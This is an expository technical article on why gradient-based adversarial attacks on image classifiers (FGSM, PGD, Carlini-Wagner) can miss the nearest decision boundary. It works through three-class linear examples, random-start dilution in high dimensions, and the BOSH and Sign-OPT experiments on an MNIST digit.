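# Why gradient-based attacks on neural networks can miss the nearest decision boundary

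## Three gradient attacks and the boundary they try to reach

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The alteration is often invisible. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image-recognition network GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph by changing each pixel by roughly the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can store. Researchers call a program that looks for such alterations an attack, and they use attacks mainly to measure how robust a model is. They consider a model robust if even the best available attack has to change an image a great deal before the model misclassifies it.

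Much of this measuring relies on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W). These are white-box attacks, which have access to the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a score changes when each pixel changes slightly, so it provides only local information. An attack that relies on gradients can stall before the model errs, or succeed with a larger change than necessary. In both cases, the model looks more robust than it is.

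### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on. A last function, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that one can read as probabilities. Softmax preserves order, so the class with the largest logit is the predicted class. For an input whose true class is y, the margin is

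m(x) = Z_y(x) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x),

the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The model misclassifies the input when the margin falls below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, and an attack on a correctly classified image has to get from x to the part of that boundary where the true class loses its lead.

The distance to the decision boundary depends on how it is measured. The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that switching a single grey pixel from fully off to fully on is a change of 1.0 under both norms. But the norms differ for changes spread over many pixels. In a 28-by-28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1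 produces a change with an L∞ norm of 0.1 but an L2 norm of 2.8. The nearest boundary point under one norm therefore need not be the nearest under the other.

### Two problems, and what an attack's answer is worth

One way to pose the attacker's task is to ask for the smallest change that alters the class:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) < 0, with x + δ still a valid image.

The smallest distance that solves this is the minimum adversarial distortion. The other way is to fix a radius ε and ask for the highest loss within the ball of that radius around x:

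maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. Researchers run such an attack on every image in a test set and report the robust accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly afterwards.

With more than two classes, the loss is an imperfect proxy for the margin. Suppose that at one point in the ball, a three-class model assigns probability 0.36 to the true class and 0.33 and 0.31 to the others, while at a second point it assigns 0.45 to the true class and 0.55 to another class. The loss is higher at the first point, even though the model still classifies that point correctly.

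Neither problem has a closed-form solution for a neural network, so attacks search for adversarial examples. Finding one at distance d gives only an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, because a closer one may exist. A failed attack does not prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that high published robust accuracy may therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation, a fixed sequence of four attacks called AutoAttack, cannot distinguish the two. For each image, they instead take the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool achieves, which gives a tighter bound but still an upper one.

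Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows how far off such a reading can be. It trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an identical network, dividing the logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks and succeeded on every image. On MNIST, with target classes picked at random, their average L2 distance was 2.2, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network. The older attacks had mostly failed because, with T = 100, the distilled network's logits were many times larger than before, which pushed the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit numbers. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients give an attack no useful direction although adversarial examples lie nearby.

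An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary's shape. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves each tie between logits, and therefore the decision boundary, exactly where it was. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) also stresses this invariance. However, FGSM still failed against distilled networks even after a correction for the scale of the logits, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

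### FGSM: one signed step

FGSM starts from the highest-loss problem and replaces the loss by its tangent at x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · g, where g = ∇ₓL(x, y).

Under an L∞ limit each pixel may move by up to ε independently of the rest. The best choice is therefore to move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where its entry in g is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

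The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as the main reason adversarial examples exist. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the step is exactly the most damaging change in the ball. Their logistic model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. A deeper network on all ten MNIST digits misclassified 89.4% of its attacked inputs.

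A single-step attack moves the full distance ε however close the boundary is. On a nonlinear network, it can therefore jump over a thin region of misclassified inputs and land where the model is correct again. Carlini and Wagner gave the method a fairer test by searching for the smallest ε that worked. With random target classes on MNIST, it still reached the target for only 42% of images, at an average L∞ distance of 0.26, while their own attack reached it for every image at an average of 0.16.

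### PGD: many small steps inside a ball

The natural repair is to recompute the gradient along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step and clipped the result after each step so that it stayed within ε of the original image. They warned that neither version guarantees a misclassification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as projected gradient descent and started it from a random point x⁰ in the ball. From there it repeats

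xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ ball the projection is plain clipping: a pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from x itself.

PGD's settings matter more than its formula suggests. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Each pixel's allowed range is then 0.6 wide, but 40 steps cover only 0.4, so a pixel that starts at one end of its range cannot reach the other. The attack can therefore fall short of the boundary even when nothing traps it along the way. PGD also tests only one ε per run, so finding the distance to the boundary requires more runs at other radii.

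PGD has a second use, in adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it classifies them correctly. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation the weights θ solve

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

with PGD standing in for the inner maximum at every training step and E denoting the average over the data. They trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Its robust accuracy came out at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. These are three readings of one unchanged network, and the most one can conclude is that the true figure is no higher than the lowest of them.

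### C&W: distance plus a penalty

The Carlini-Wagner attack addresses the smallest-change problem directly. The condition that the class must change is awkward for a gradient method, so Carlini and Wagner moved it into the objective as a penalty. In the form for an attack that will accept any wrong class, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, set beside PGD, the attack solves

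minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( m(x + δ), 0 ).

The distance term pulls the point back towards x. While the margin is positive, the penalty pushes the point towards the boundary. Past the boundary, the penalty is zero and only the distance term moves the point. When the search works, the point settles at the boundary.

Valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and clipping them can leave the search on a flat spot with no gradient. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by a change of variables. They search over an unconstrained w and set

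x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1),

which always lies between 0 and 1 because tanh lies between −1 and 1.

The effect of the constant c is easiest to see when the margin is exactly linear, with gradient a and starting value m₀, and the limits on pixel values are ignored. The pull toward x and the push toward the boundary then balance at a distance of c‖a‖/2 from x, while the boundary lies at a distance of m₀/‖a‖. If c is below 2m₀/‖a‖², the search stops short of the boundary and the attack fails. For every larger c, the minimum is exactly at the nearest boundary point.

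On real networks, the attack's result depends on c. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found more distant examples. They attribute the greater distance to greedy early steps, because a large c makes the search reduce the penalty as fast as possible and neglect distance. They therefore use 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps, to find the smallest c that works. For 70% of images, this c gave a distance within 5% of the best result over all values of c, and for 98% it was within 30%. That best result is itself only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

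Carlini and Wagner also deliberately chose to write the penalty in logits. They compared seven penalties and found that the worst, cross-entropy, produced adversarial examples three times as far from the original image as the best did. The gradient of cross-entropy was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and around ½ at the closest adversarial example, so no single c could keep the penalty and distance terms in balance throughout.

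They also acknowledged that gradient descent can end in a local minimum, a point that no small move improves though a better one exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, they ran it from several random points, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Even so, the attack missed the minimum in one of their own comparisons. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, their L∞ version found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.0092, while the much simpler repeated FGSM averaged 0.0078.

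### Flat pieces, kinks and smooth bends

Most networks in these experiments use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, v) for an input v. Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, passing its input through unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions with flat faces, and the network is linear within each region. Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that nonlinearity occurs only where regions meet. They prove that in a fully connected network, a region has on average at most 2n neighbours, where n is the number of inputs. For MNIST images, this upper bound on the average is 1,568.

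The decision boundary inherits this structure. Within one region, any points where two logits are equal form a piece of a plane, and the pieces join at kinks. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) gives the L2 distance from a point to the piece in its own region as the gap between the two logits divided by the length of that gap's gradient. This formula holds only if the perpendicular from the point to the plane meets it inside the region. Otherwise the piece is farther away, or the region contains none. The boundary can have many pieces even in two dimensions. Piwek and colleagues counted 491 in the boundary of one small classifier, and 254 after adversarial training on the same task.

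*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. This is evidence against the view that a network is simply linear around each input. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit is close to linear along the straight line from image to adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because the logit's slope can change slightly at many region boundaries while the logit stays close to linear overall.

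Smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish remove these kinks. The boundary between two classes is then smooth wherever the difference between their logits has a nonzero gradient, although corners remain where three classes tie. A smooth boundary can still bend sharply. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) calculates that a boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the network's depth. In a ReLU network, by contrast, curvature is strictly speaking zero or undefined everywhere, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) acknowledges. Researchers estimate curvature in these networks with finite differences, which in effect measure a smoothed version of the boundary.

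Having several local minima of distance from the input is different from having kinks or curvature, though people call all three "non-smooth". A boundary made of two parallel planes, one on each side of the input, has no kinks or curvature but has a local minimum on each plane. The boundary of a wedge of misclassified inputs with its tip towards the input has a kink but only one local minimum.

In a linear model with two classes, the gradient has the same direction everywhere and leads straight to the nearest boundary point. In a network, the gradient at x gives the rate at which the margin falls over the next small step, but an attacker needs to know how far to move in a given direction before the class changes. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) therefore claims that following the gradient, as FGSM, PGD and C&W do, need not lead to the nearest boundary point.

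## A small worked example of a gradient walk that goes the wrong way

The direction cost of a given direction is how far one must go from the input along it before the predicted class changes. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, built an attack that minimises this quantity. For an input x₀ of class y they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y,

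where f returns the predicted class and θ is the direction. The smallest g over all directions is the minimum adversarial distortion in the L2 norm. Measuring g for one direction requires neither gradients nor logits. Their program steps outwards until the class changes and then bisects the last step. Some rays never leave the true class. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-label Attacks* (2025) sets their cost to infinity, while Zhang and Yu (2023), in *BO-DBA*, cap it at a maximum distance.

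### What a badly aimed direction costs

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point lies at distance d. Let φ be the angle between the chosen direction and the perpendicular to the boundary. Moving a distance t along the chosen direction brings one t cos φ closer to the boundary, so the direction cost is

t = d / cos φ.

Small errors in aim add little distance. A ray 10° off the perpendicular travels 1.5% farther to reach the boundary, and a ray 60° off travels twice as far. At 90° or more, the ray never reaches the boundary.

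In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to 90° from the perpendicular to the boundary. If the perpendicular is the first coordinate axis and the random direction is a unit vector (u₁, …, uₙ), then cos φ = u₁. The squares u₁², …, uₙ² add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an average of 1/n. The typical size of cos φ is therefore 1/√n, and the distance to the boundary along the random direction is about d√n. That is 28d for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, at an angle of about 88°, and 55d for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

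The distance to the boundary along a random line varies widely. Even if the attacker can move either way along the line, the distance exceeds roughly 1.5d√n for half of all lines, and the average is infinite because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves bounds of this order for linear classifiers, along with a more general result that applies to partly informed searches. If an attacker picks m random directions and then finds the best combination of them, the distance drops to about d√(n/m). In an image with 10,000 values, 100 random directions are enough to bring the distance within a factor of ten of the minimum. On four image networks, the measured ratio between this distance and the minimum was on average within 10% of the prediction for m down to a hundredth of n. Both distances were found with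 an iterative attack, so each is an upper bound on the true distance.

Curvature changes the formula. Where the boundary bulges towards the input, an oblique ray reaches it later than it would reach the tangent plane, or misses it. Where the boundary curves around the input, the ray reaches it sooner. Fawzi and colleagues bound the relative error by a multiple of dκ tan²φ, where κ is the curvature. For a random direction, tan²φ is about n, so their d√n estimate is only guaranteed for curvatures well below 1/(nd). This condition is strict, but real networks seem to behave much as the estimate predicts. For example, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows a cross-section along two random directions in which the boundary is very far from the image.

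An attack therefore needs a way to choose a direction, and the gradient is the obvious choice. In a linear model with two classes, the boundary is flat and following the gradient gives φ = 0. Adding a third class can make φ nonzero.

### Three classes on a line

Suppose a linear classifier's logits depend on a single coordinate x, and the input is at x = 0. The true class's logit exceeds class A's by 3(1 − x) and class B's by 8(0.6 + x). The prediction changes to A at x = 1 and to B at x = −0.6, so the decision boundary is 1.0 away to the right and 0.6 away to the left. The margin is the smaller of the two logit differences.

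| x | Lead over A | Lead over B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 5.4 | −1.6 | B |
| −0.6 | 4.8 | 0 | tie with B |
| −0.164 | 3.49 | 3.49 | true class |
| 0 | 3 | 4.8 | true class |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 | true class |
| 1.0 | 0 | 12.8 | tie with A |

At x = 0 class A is the runner-up, so the margin is 3(1 − x) and falls fastest to the right. The gradient of this margin does not depend on class B, although B's boundary is closer. The top class leads B by 4.8 and A by only 3, but its lead over B shrinks by 8 per unit of distance, compared with 3 for A. Dividing each lead by the rate at which it shrinks gives a distance of 3/3 = 1.0 to A's boundary and 4.8/8 = 0.6 to B's. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves that this ratio identifies the nearest class in any linear classifier, and describes it as distance over speed.

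With an attack radius of ε = 0.8, there is an adversarial example within range at x = −0.8, where B is ahead by 1.6. FGSM takes one step of 0.8 to the right and lands where the true class still leads A by 0.6. PGD from 0 takes several smaller steps and ends at the same point, and neither more steps nor a smaller step size changes that. To reach B, the attack would first have to raise the margin from 3 to 3.49, which an attack that only lowers the margin cannot do.

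FGSM and PGD usually follow the cross-entropy loss, which takes every class into account:

L(x) = ln( 1 + e^(−3(1−x)) + e^(−8(0.6+x)) ).

The slope of the cross-entropy loss has the same sign as 3e^(−3(1−x)) − 8e^(−8(0.6+x)). At x = 0 this is 0.149 − 0.066, which is positive, so an attack using this loss also moves to the right.

The walk fails only at radii between 0.6 and 1.0. Below 0.6 there is no boundary within the radius, and above 1.0 the walk to the right reaches one. Someone who ran PGD from 0 at a series of radii would therefore estimate the distance to the boundary as 1.0, two thirds more than the true distance of 0.6.

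The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the same mistake, but it is harder to notice because the attack reports a success. Starting from 0, it needs a c of at least 2m₀/‖a‖² = 2 · 3/3² = 2/3 to reach class A's boundary. Its binary search therefore ends near 2/3 and returns an adversarial example at distance 1.0. No value of c fixes this, because c changes only the strength of the penalty's push, not its direction.

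Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced an example of this kind in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, with three linear logits on one coordinate and only one wrong class within reach. To check how often such a layout arises by chance, they generated a million three-class linear classifiers on one coordinate, with weights and biases drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and set the radius to 1. PGD with two random starts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was within reach. So this failure is fairly uncommon in random classifiers on a line, at least for an attack with two random starts.

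### Where a walk has to start

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given walk ends at the same optimum. In the example, each basin is an interval, and the point dividing them is easy to find.

Under the margin loss, the walk turns left once B is the runner-up. The two leads are equal when

3(1 − x) = 8(0.6 + x), so 11x = −1.8 and x ≈ −0.164.

Under cross-entropy the dividing point is where the slope of L vanishes:

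3e^(−3+3x) = 8e^(−4.8−8x), so e^(11x) = (8/3)e^(−1.8) and x = (0.981 − 1.8)/11 ≈ −0.074.

Cross-entropy gives B the larger basin because it weights each class's slope by that class's probability. B's steep slope therefore affects the gradient even while B ranks third.

Both losses are convex here, as Gowal and colleagues note. Convexity helps a search for a minimum, but these attacks look for a maximum. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. The walk climbs to whichever end is uphill from its starting point, so the starting point alone determines where it finishes.

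If PGD's random start is uniform on [−0.8, 0.8], the chance of landing in B's basin is

(0.8 − 0.164)/1.6 ≈ 40% under the margin loss, and (0.8 − 0.074)/1.6 ≈ 45% under cross-entropy.

Under the margin loss, at least one of two independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.602² ≈ 64%, and at least one of ten with probability above 99%. On a line, random restarts therefore fix the problem with little compute.

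The dividing point under cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by k moves it to (0.981 − 1.8k)/(11k). For large k it approaches −0.164, the value for the margin loss. For k = 1/2 it is +0.015, which puts the input in B's basin, so FGSM from 0 goes left and succeeds. This rescaled classifier makes the same predictions as the original everywhere, but FGSM at the same radius fails on the original.

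### Random starts in many dimensions

Suppose next that x is the value of one pixel in an n-pixel image and the logits ignore all the others. If we leave aside the limits on pixel values, the boundaries are the planes x = 1 and x = −0.6. The attack searches an L2 ball of radius 0.8 and follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) allows this normalisation, among others, in the PGD step. The gradient has no component along the other pixels, so the starting value of x still determines which way the walk goes, and the dividing points stay at −0.164 and −0.074.

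The random start is another matter. The slice of the ball at a given x is itself a ball, of dimension n − 1 and radius √(0.64 − x²), so the density of x is proportional to

(1 − (x/0.8)²)^((n−1)/2).

For n = 1 the exponent is zero and the density is flat, which reproduces the 40%. For n = 784 the exponent is 391.5, and the density at x = −0.164 is one 18-millionth of its value at the centre. The standard deviation of x is 0.8/√786 ≈ 0.0285, so a start must be at least 5.7 standard deviations from the centre to fall in B's basin under the margin loss, or 2.6 under cross-entropy. Integrating the density beyond each dividing point gives the chance of success per start.

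| Dimensions | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 17% |
| 784 | 3.5 in a billion | 0.45% |
| 3,072 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 9 million |

This is the same √n that appears for a random direction. A random start moves the image by nearly 0.8, but almost entirely in directions that do not affect the logits. In 784 dimensions, the attack would need about 290 million random starts, on average, to succeed once under the margin loss. Under cross-entropy it would need about 220, so a run with 100 restarts would still miss the adversarial example nearly two times in three.

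An L∞ ball dilutes random starts in the same way only if the logits depend on many pixels. The usual start draws each pixel independently from [−0.8, 0.8], so if the logits depend on a single pixel, the chance of success stays at 40% for any n. But image classifiers spread their weights over many pixels. Now let x be the average change over all 784 pixels, each counted with a plus or minus sign according to its weight. The L∞ distances to the two boundaries are still 1.0 and 0.6, and a signed step still moves x by the full step size. At a random start, though, x is an average of 784 independent numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.8/√(3 · 784) ≈ 0.0165. The chance of success falls to about three in a million under cross-entropy and to less than one in 10²² under the margin loss. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) likewise requires a randomly chosen weight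 vector for its result that random noise must be about √n times as large as the distance to the boundary, and such a vector is very unlikely to concentrate its weight on one pixel.

These figures come from a linear model, where a random start can help almost only by changing which class is the runner-up. In a network the gradient also varies from place to place, so a start that barely changes the logits could still give the walk a different first direction. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, give some evidence that random starts do barely change the logits. They compared the logits at uniform random starts around images for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and two starts for the same image had logits only 0.38 apart on average. When they instead chose a random weighting of the logits and took two gradient steps to increase the weighted sum, the average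 distance was 6.41. Uniform starts that are far apart as images can therefore have nearly the same logits. Finding out whether that makes restarts useless in practice would take experiments with restarts on real networks.

### Kinks are neither necessary nor sufficient

Traps of this sort can occur without a jagged boundary. The three-class example is a case of the two parallel planes described earlier, which have no kinks or curvature. The margin does have a kink at x = −0.164, where the runner-up changes, but cross-entropy is smooth everywhere and leads to the same failure, so a trap doesn't need a kink in the loss either.

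Nor does a kink in the boundary create a trap by itself, as the wedge pointing at the input already suggested. Put the input at the origin of a plane and let the wedge consist of all points with x₁ ≥ 1 + |x₂|. A boundary point at height x₂ = s has squared distance (1 + |s|)² + s² from the input, which grows as s moves away from zero in either direction, so the only local minimum is the tip at (1, 0). In terms of direction cost, a ray at angle φ to the horizontal axis reaches the wedge after

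1 / (cos φ − |sin φ|),

as long as φ is less than 45° either way. The cost is 1 at φ = 0, 1.23 at 10° and 2.73 at 30°. It has a kink at its lowest point, but every small turn towards that point lowers it. A walk may zigzag across the line x₂ = 0 on its way, and oscillation at kinks is a real problem for some attacks, but no second boundary point exists at which it could settle.

The distance from the input to the wedge, measured along each direction, has only one local minimum because the wedge is convex. The same holds for any convex misclassified region. The part of such a region within distance r of the input is the overlap of two convex sets, so it is in one piece. If the distance had a second, higher local minimum, that part would be in two pieces for some r.

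The situation changes if the wedge is turned round, so that the model classifies an input correctly only where x₁ + x₂ < 1 and x₁ − x₂ < 1.4. The input is again at the origin. The two edges lie at distances 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99. The perpendiculars from the origin meet them at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, −0.7). Each point satisfies the other edge's inequality, so both are on the boundary, and each is a local minimum of distance. The kink, where the edges meet at (1.2, −0.2), is 1.22 away and is a local maximum. It could be rounded off without moving either minimum.

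The minimum a gradient walk reaches depends on the logits. If the true class leads the class across the nearer edge by 2(1 − x₁ − x₂) and the class across the farther edge by 1.4 − x₁ + x₂, its leads at the origin are 2 and 1.4. The margin is the smaller lead, so following its gradient takes the walk toward the farther edge. The walk ends at (0.7, −0.7), having stayed the same distance from the nearer edge throughout, and is then 40% farther from the input than the nearer edge is.

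The same thing can happen in any linear classifier with more than two classes. The true class wins where all its leads are positive, which is a convex region with at most one flat face per rival class. Each face that contains the foot of the perpendicular from the input adds a local minimum of distance, so a linear model with 1,000 classes could have as many as 999. Faces of different classes meet at corners, where Fawzi and colleagues point out that the curvature can be infinite even for a linear classifier. The local minima in this case are on the flat faces, but they are easy to confuse with the corners because the two occur together.

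Curvature alone does not create a trap either. Cheng and colleagues illustrate a classifier whose decision boundary is a circle of radius 0.63. Any input inside the circle, except at its centre, has a single nearest boundary point and no other local minimum of the distance to the boundary.

An attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example can go wrong when distance, restricted to the boundary, has several local minima. PGD can go wrong when the loss within the ball has several local maxima. These conditions often occur together, as in the three-class example, but not always. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one coordinate, two classes and a radius of 2. The two logits are nonlinear, and at the input their gradients pull in opposite directions. The true class's logit changes faster, so the walk goes right and ends at +2, where the model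 is still correct. Every adversarial example within the radius lies to the left. The walk gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss on the correct side of the boundary, and the ball contains no farther stretch of boundary that could have drawn it away. Aiming at each class separately would immediately solve the three-class example, but it does not help here because there is only one wrong class.

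## Four hundred starting points on one handwritten digit: the BOSH experiment

In the three-class example, hundreds of random starts could all lead to the same wrong place. Xiao and colleagues ran a comparable test on a trained network, attacking one MNIST digit from about 400 random starting points, once with C&W and once with a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted class. Their appendix explains their claim about gradients by arguing that a decision boundary can be "very unsmooth" and that the distance to it depends on the direction.

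The figure beside this claim is a drawing of a possible boundary. The measured pictures, in the main text, are two-dimensional slices of the input space, each drawn through two end points that the attack had found. A slice chosen this way is likely to show two places where the boundary comes near the input, so we cannot use it to judge how common such places are. A ridge between the two points also does not prove that a walk is trapped at either of them, because a digit has 784 pixel values and a downhill route from one point to the other may run outside the slice. The distances at which the walks ended are better evidence.

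### A walk over directions

The decision-based attack in this test was Sign-OPT, which tries to minimise g(θ), the distance to the decision boundary in direction θ. Its predecessor, the OPT-attack of Cheng and colleagues, estimates the slope of g by turning the direction slightly at random, measuring g again and dividing the change by the size of the turn. It averages 20 of these estimates before each step. Each measurement of g requires a bisection, so a single estimate takes many queries to the model.

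Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, saw that the walk can do without the size of the change and needs only its sign, which costs one query. The program takes the slightly turned direction and tests the point that lies along it at the old distance. If the model misclassifies that point, the turned direction reaches the boundary sooner and its cost is lower. If the model is still correct there, the program counts the turn as a bad one. With Q random turns u₁, …, u_Q the estimate is

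ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign( g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ) ) · u_q,

and the walk moves from θ to θ − ηĝ, where a line search sets the step size η. In their experiments Q is 200.

This estimate is rough. If all the signs are right, the expected cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient of g is about

√( (2Q/π) / (2Q/π + n) ),

where n is the number of pixel values. For Q = 200 and n = 784 this is 0.37, or an angle of 68°. The walk still goes downhill on average, but it needs many steps. Cheng, Singh and their co-authors prove that it converges if g is smooth enough, in the sense that the gradient of g shrinks towards zero. Every smooth local minimum of g meets that condition, so the theorem doesn't promise the nearest boundary point.

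Sign-OPT also starts differently from C&W. It needs a direction along which the class changes, so it starts from a boundary point, usually one far from the image, and moves closer. Cheng and colleagues, in their own tests, tried 100 random directions for each image and started from the one with the nearest boundary point.

### Where the walks ended

Xiao and colleagues plotted the final L2 distances as histograms. The C&W runs all ended between 1.41 and 1.47, and the Sign-OPT runs between 1.36 and 1.55.

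The starting point therefore made little difference to C&W, whose worst run was only about 4% farther from the digit than its best. For Sign-OPT the difference was 14%. But Sign-OPT also found an adversarial example at a distance of 1.36, closer than any that C&W found in 400 runs, and it did so without using gradients or logits. Someone who saw only the C&W results would probably conclude from their close agreement that the nearest boundary point is about 1.41 away, but runs can agree without having found the global optimum.

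Simple probability leads to the same conclusion. Even if none of 400 independent starts lands in a certain basin of attraction, the chance of landing there could still be 0.75% per start, since 0.9925⁴⁰⁰ is about 5%. At 0.45% per start, the figure for cross-entropy in the 784-dimensional three-class example, all 400 starts would miss about one time in six.

Sign-OPT's wider spread could mean that the boundary has many local minima of distance and each run settled in the one it happened to reach, or that some runs had not finished. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the average distance on MNIST fell 8%, from 1.18 after 8,000 queries to 1.09 after 14,000, so some of the runs that ended near 1.55 may still have been moving toward a closer point. Whether or not the best run had finished, its adversarial example at 1.36 is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

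These results cover one digit and one network, so the histograms show that 400 C&W runs can miss a closer adversarial example, but not how often that happens.

### A pool of walks instead of one

If end points vary, the obvious remedy is to run the attack many times and keep the best result. That multiplies the computation by the number of runs, and most of it goes into walks that don't produce the best result. BOSH (Bayesian optimisation and successive halving) is designed to get most of the benefit with less computation. It is a meta-algorithm that runs on top of an existing attack and selects which walks to continue.

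BOSH uses successive halving to choose among walks from random starting points. It gives each walk a limited number of steps, ranks the walks by the distance they have reached, and drops the worse half. The remaining walks get more steps before the next cut, and this repeats until few are left.

Suppose a pool has 64 walks, each of which needs 20 rounds of steps to finish. Running them all to the end takes 1,280 rounds. If half the walks are dropped after every round, the pool has used 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127 rounds by the time the last walk has run its seventh, and that walk needs 13 more to finish. The total is 140, about a ninth as many. The risk is that halving drops a walk that starts slowly but would have reached the best end point.

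Halving can only choose among the starts it was given, so BOSH also adds new ones. It picks them with a tree Parzen estimator, a standard tool of Bayesian optimisation. (The "tree" in the name has nothing to do with decision trees.) The estimator sorts the starting points tried so far into a better group and the rest, according to the distances their walks reached. It fits a smooth probability density to each group, p_good and p_rest. Then it draws candidates from p_good and keeps the candidate for which

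p_good(θ) / p_rest(θ)

is largest. Such a candidate resembles the starts that did well and does not resemble those that did badly. If γ is the share of starts in the better group, the improvement one can expect from a candidate is proportional to 1 / (γ + (1 − γ) · p_rest/p_good), which increases with this ratio. The method assumes that good starting points lie near other good ones. If the basins were scattered finely through the space, past results would give no guidance and the new starts would be no better than random ones.

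For decision-based attacks, Xiao and colleagues report that the pool converges to better solutions than existing methods and needs about a tenth of the queries that separate random starts would take. It still needs more queries than a single walk. If fifty separate Sign-OPT walks took 14,000 queries each, they would need 700,000, and a tenfold reduction would leave 70,000, as many as five walks.

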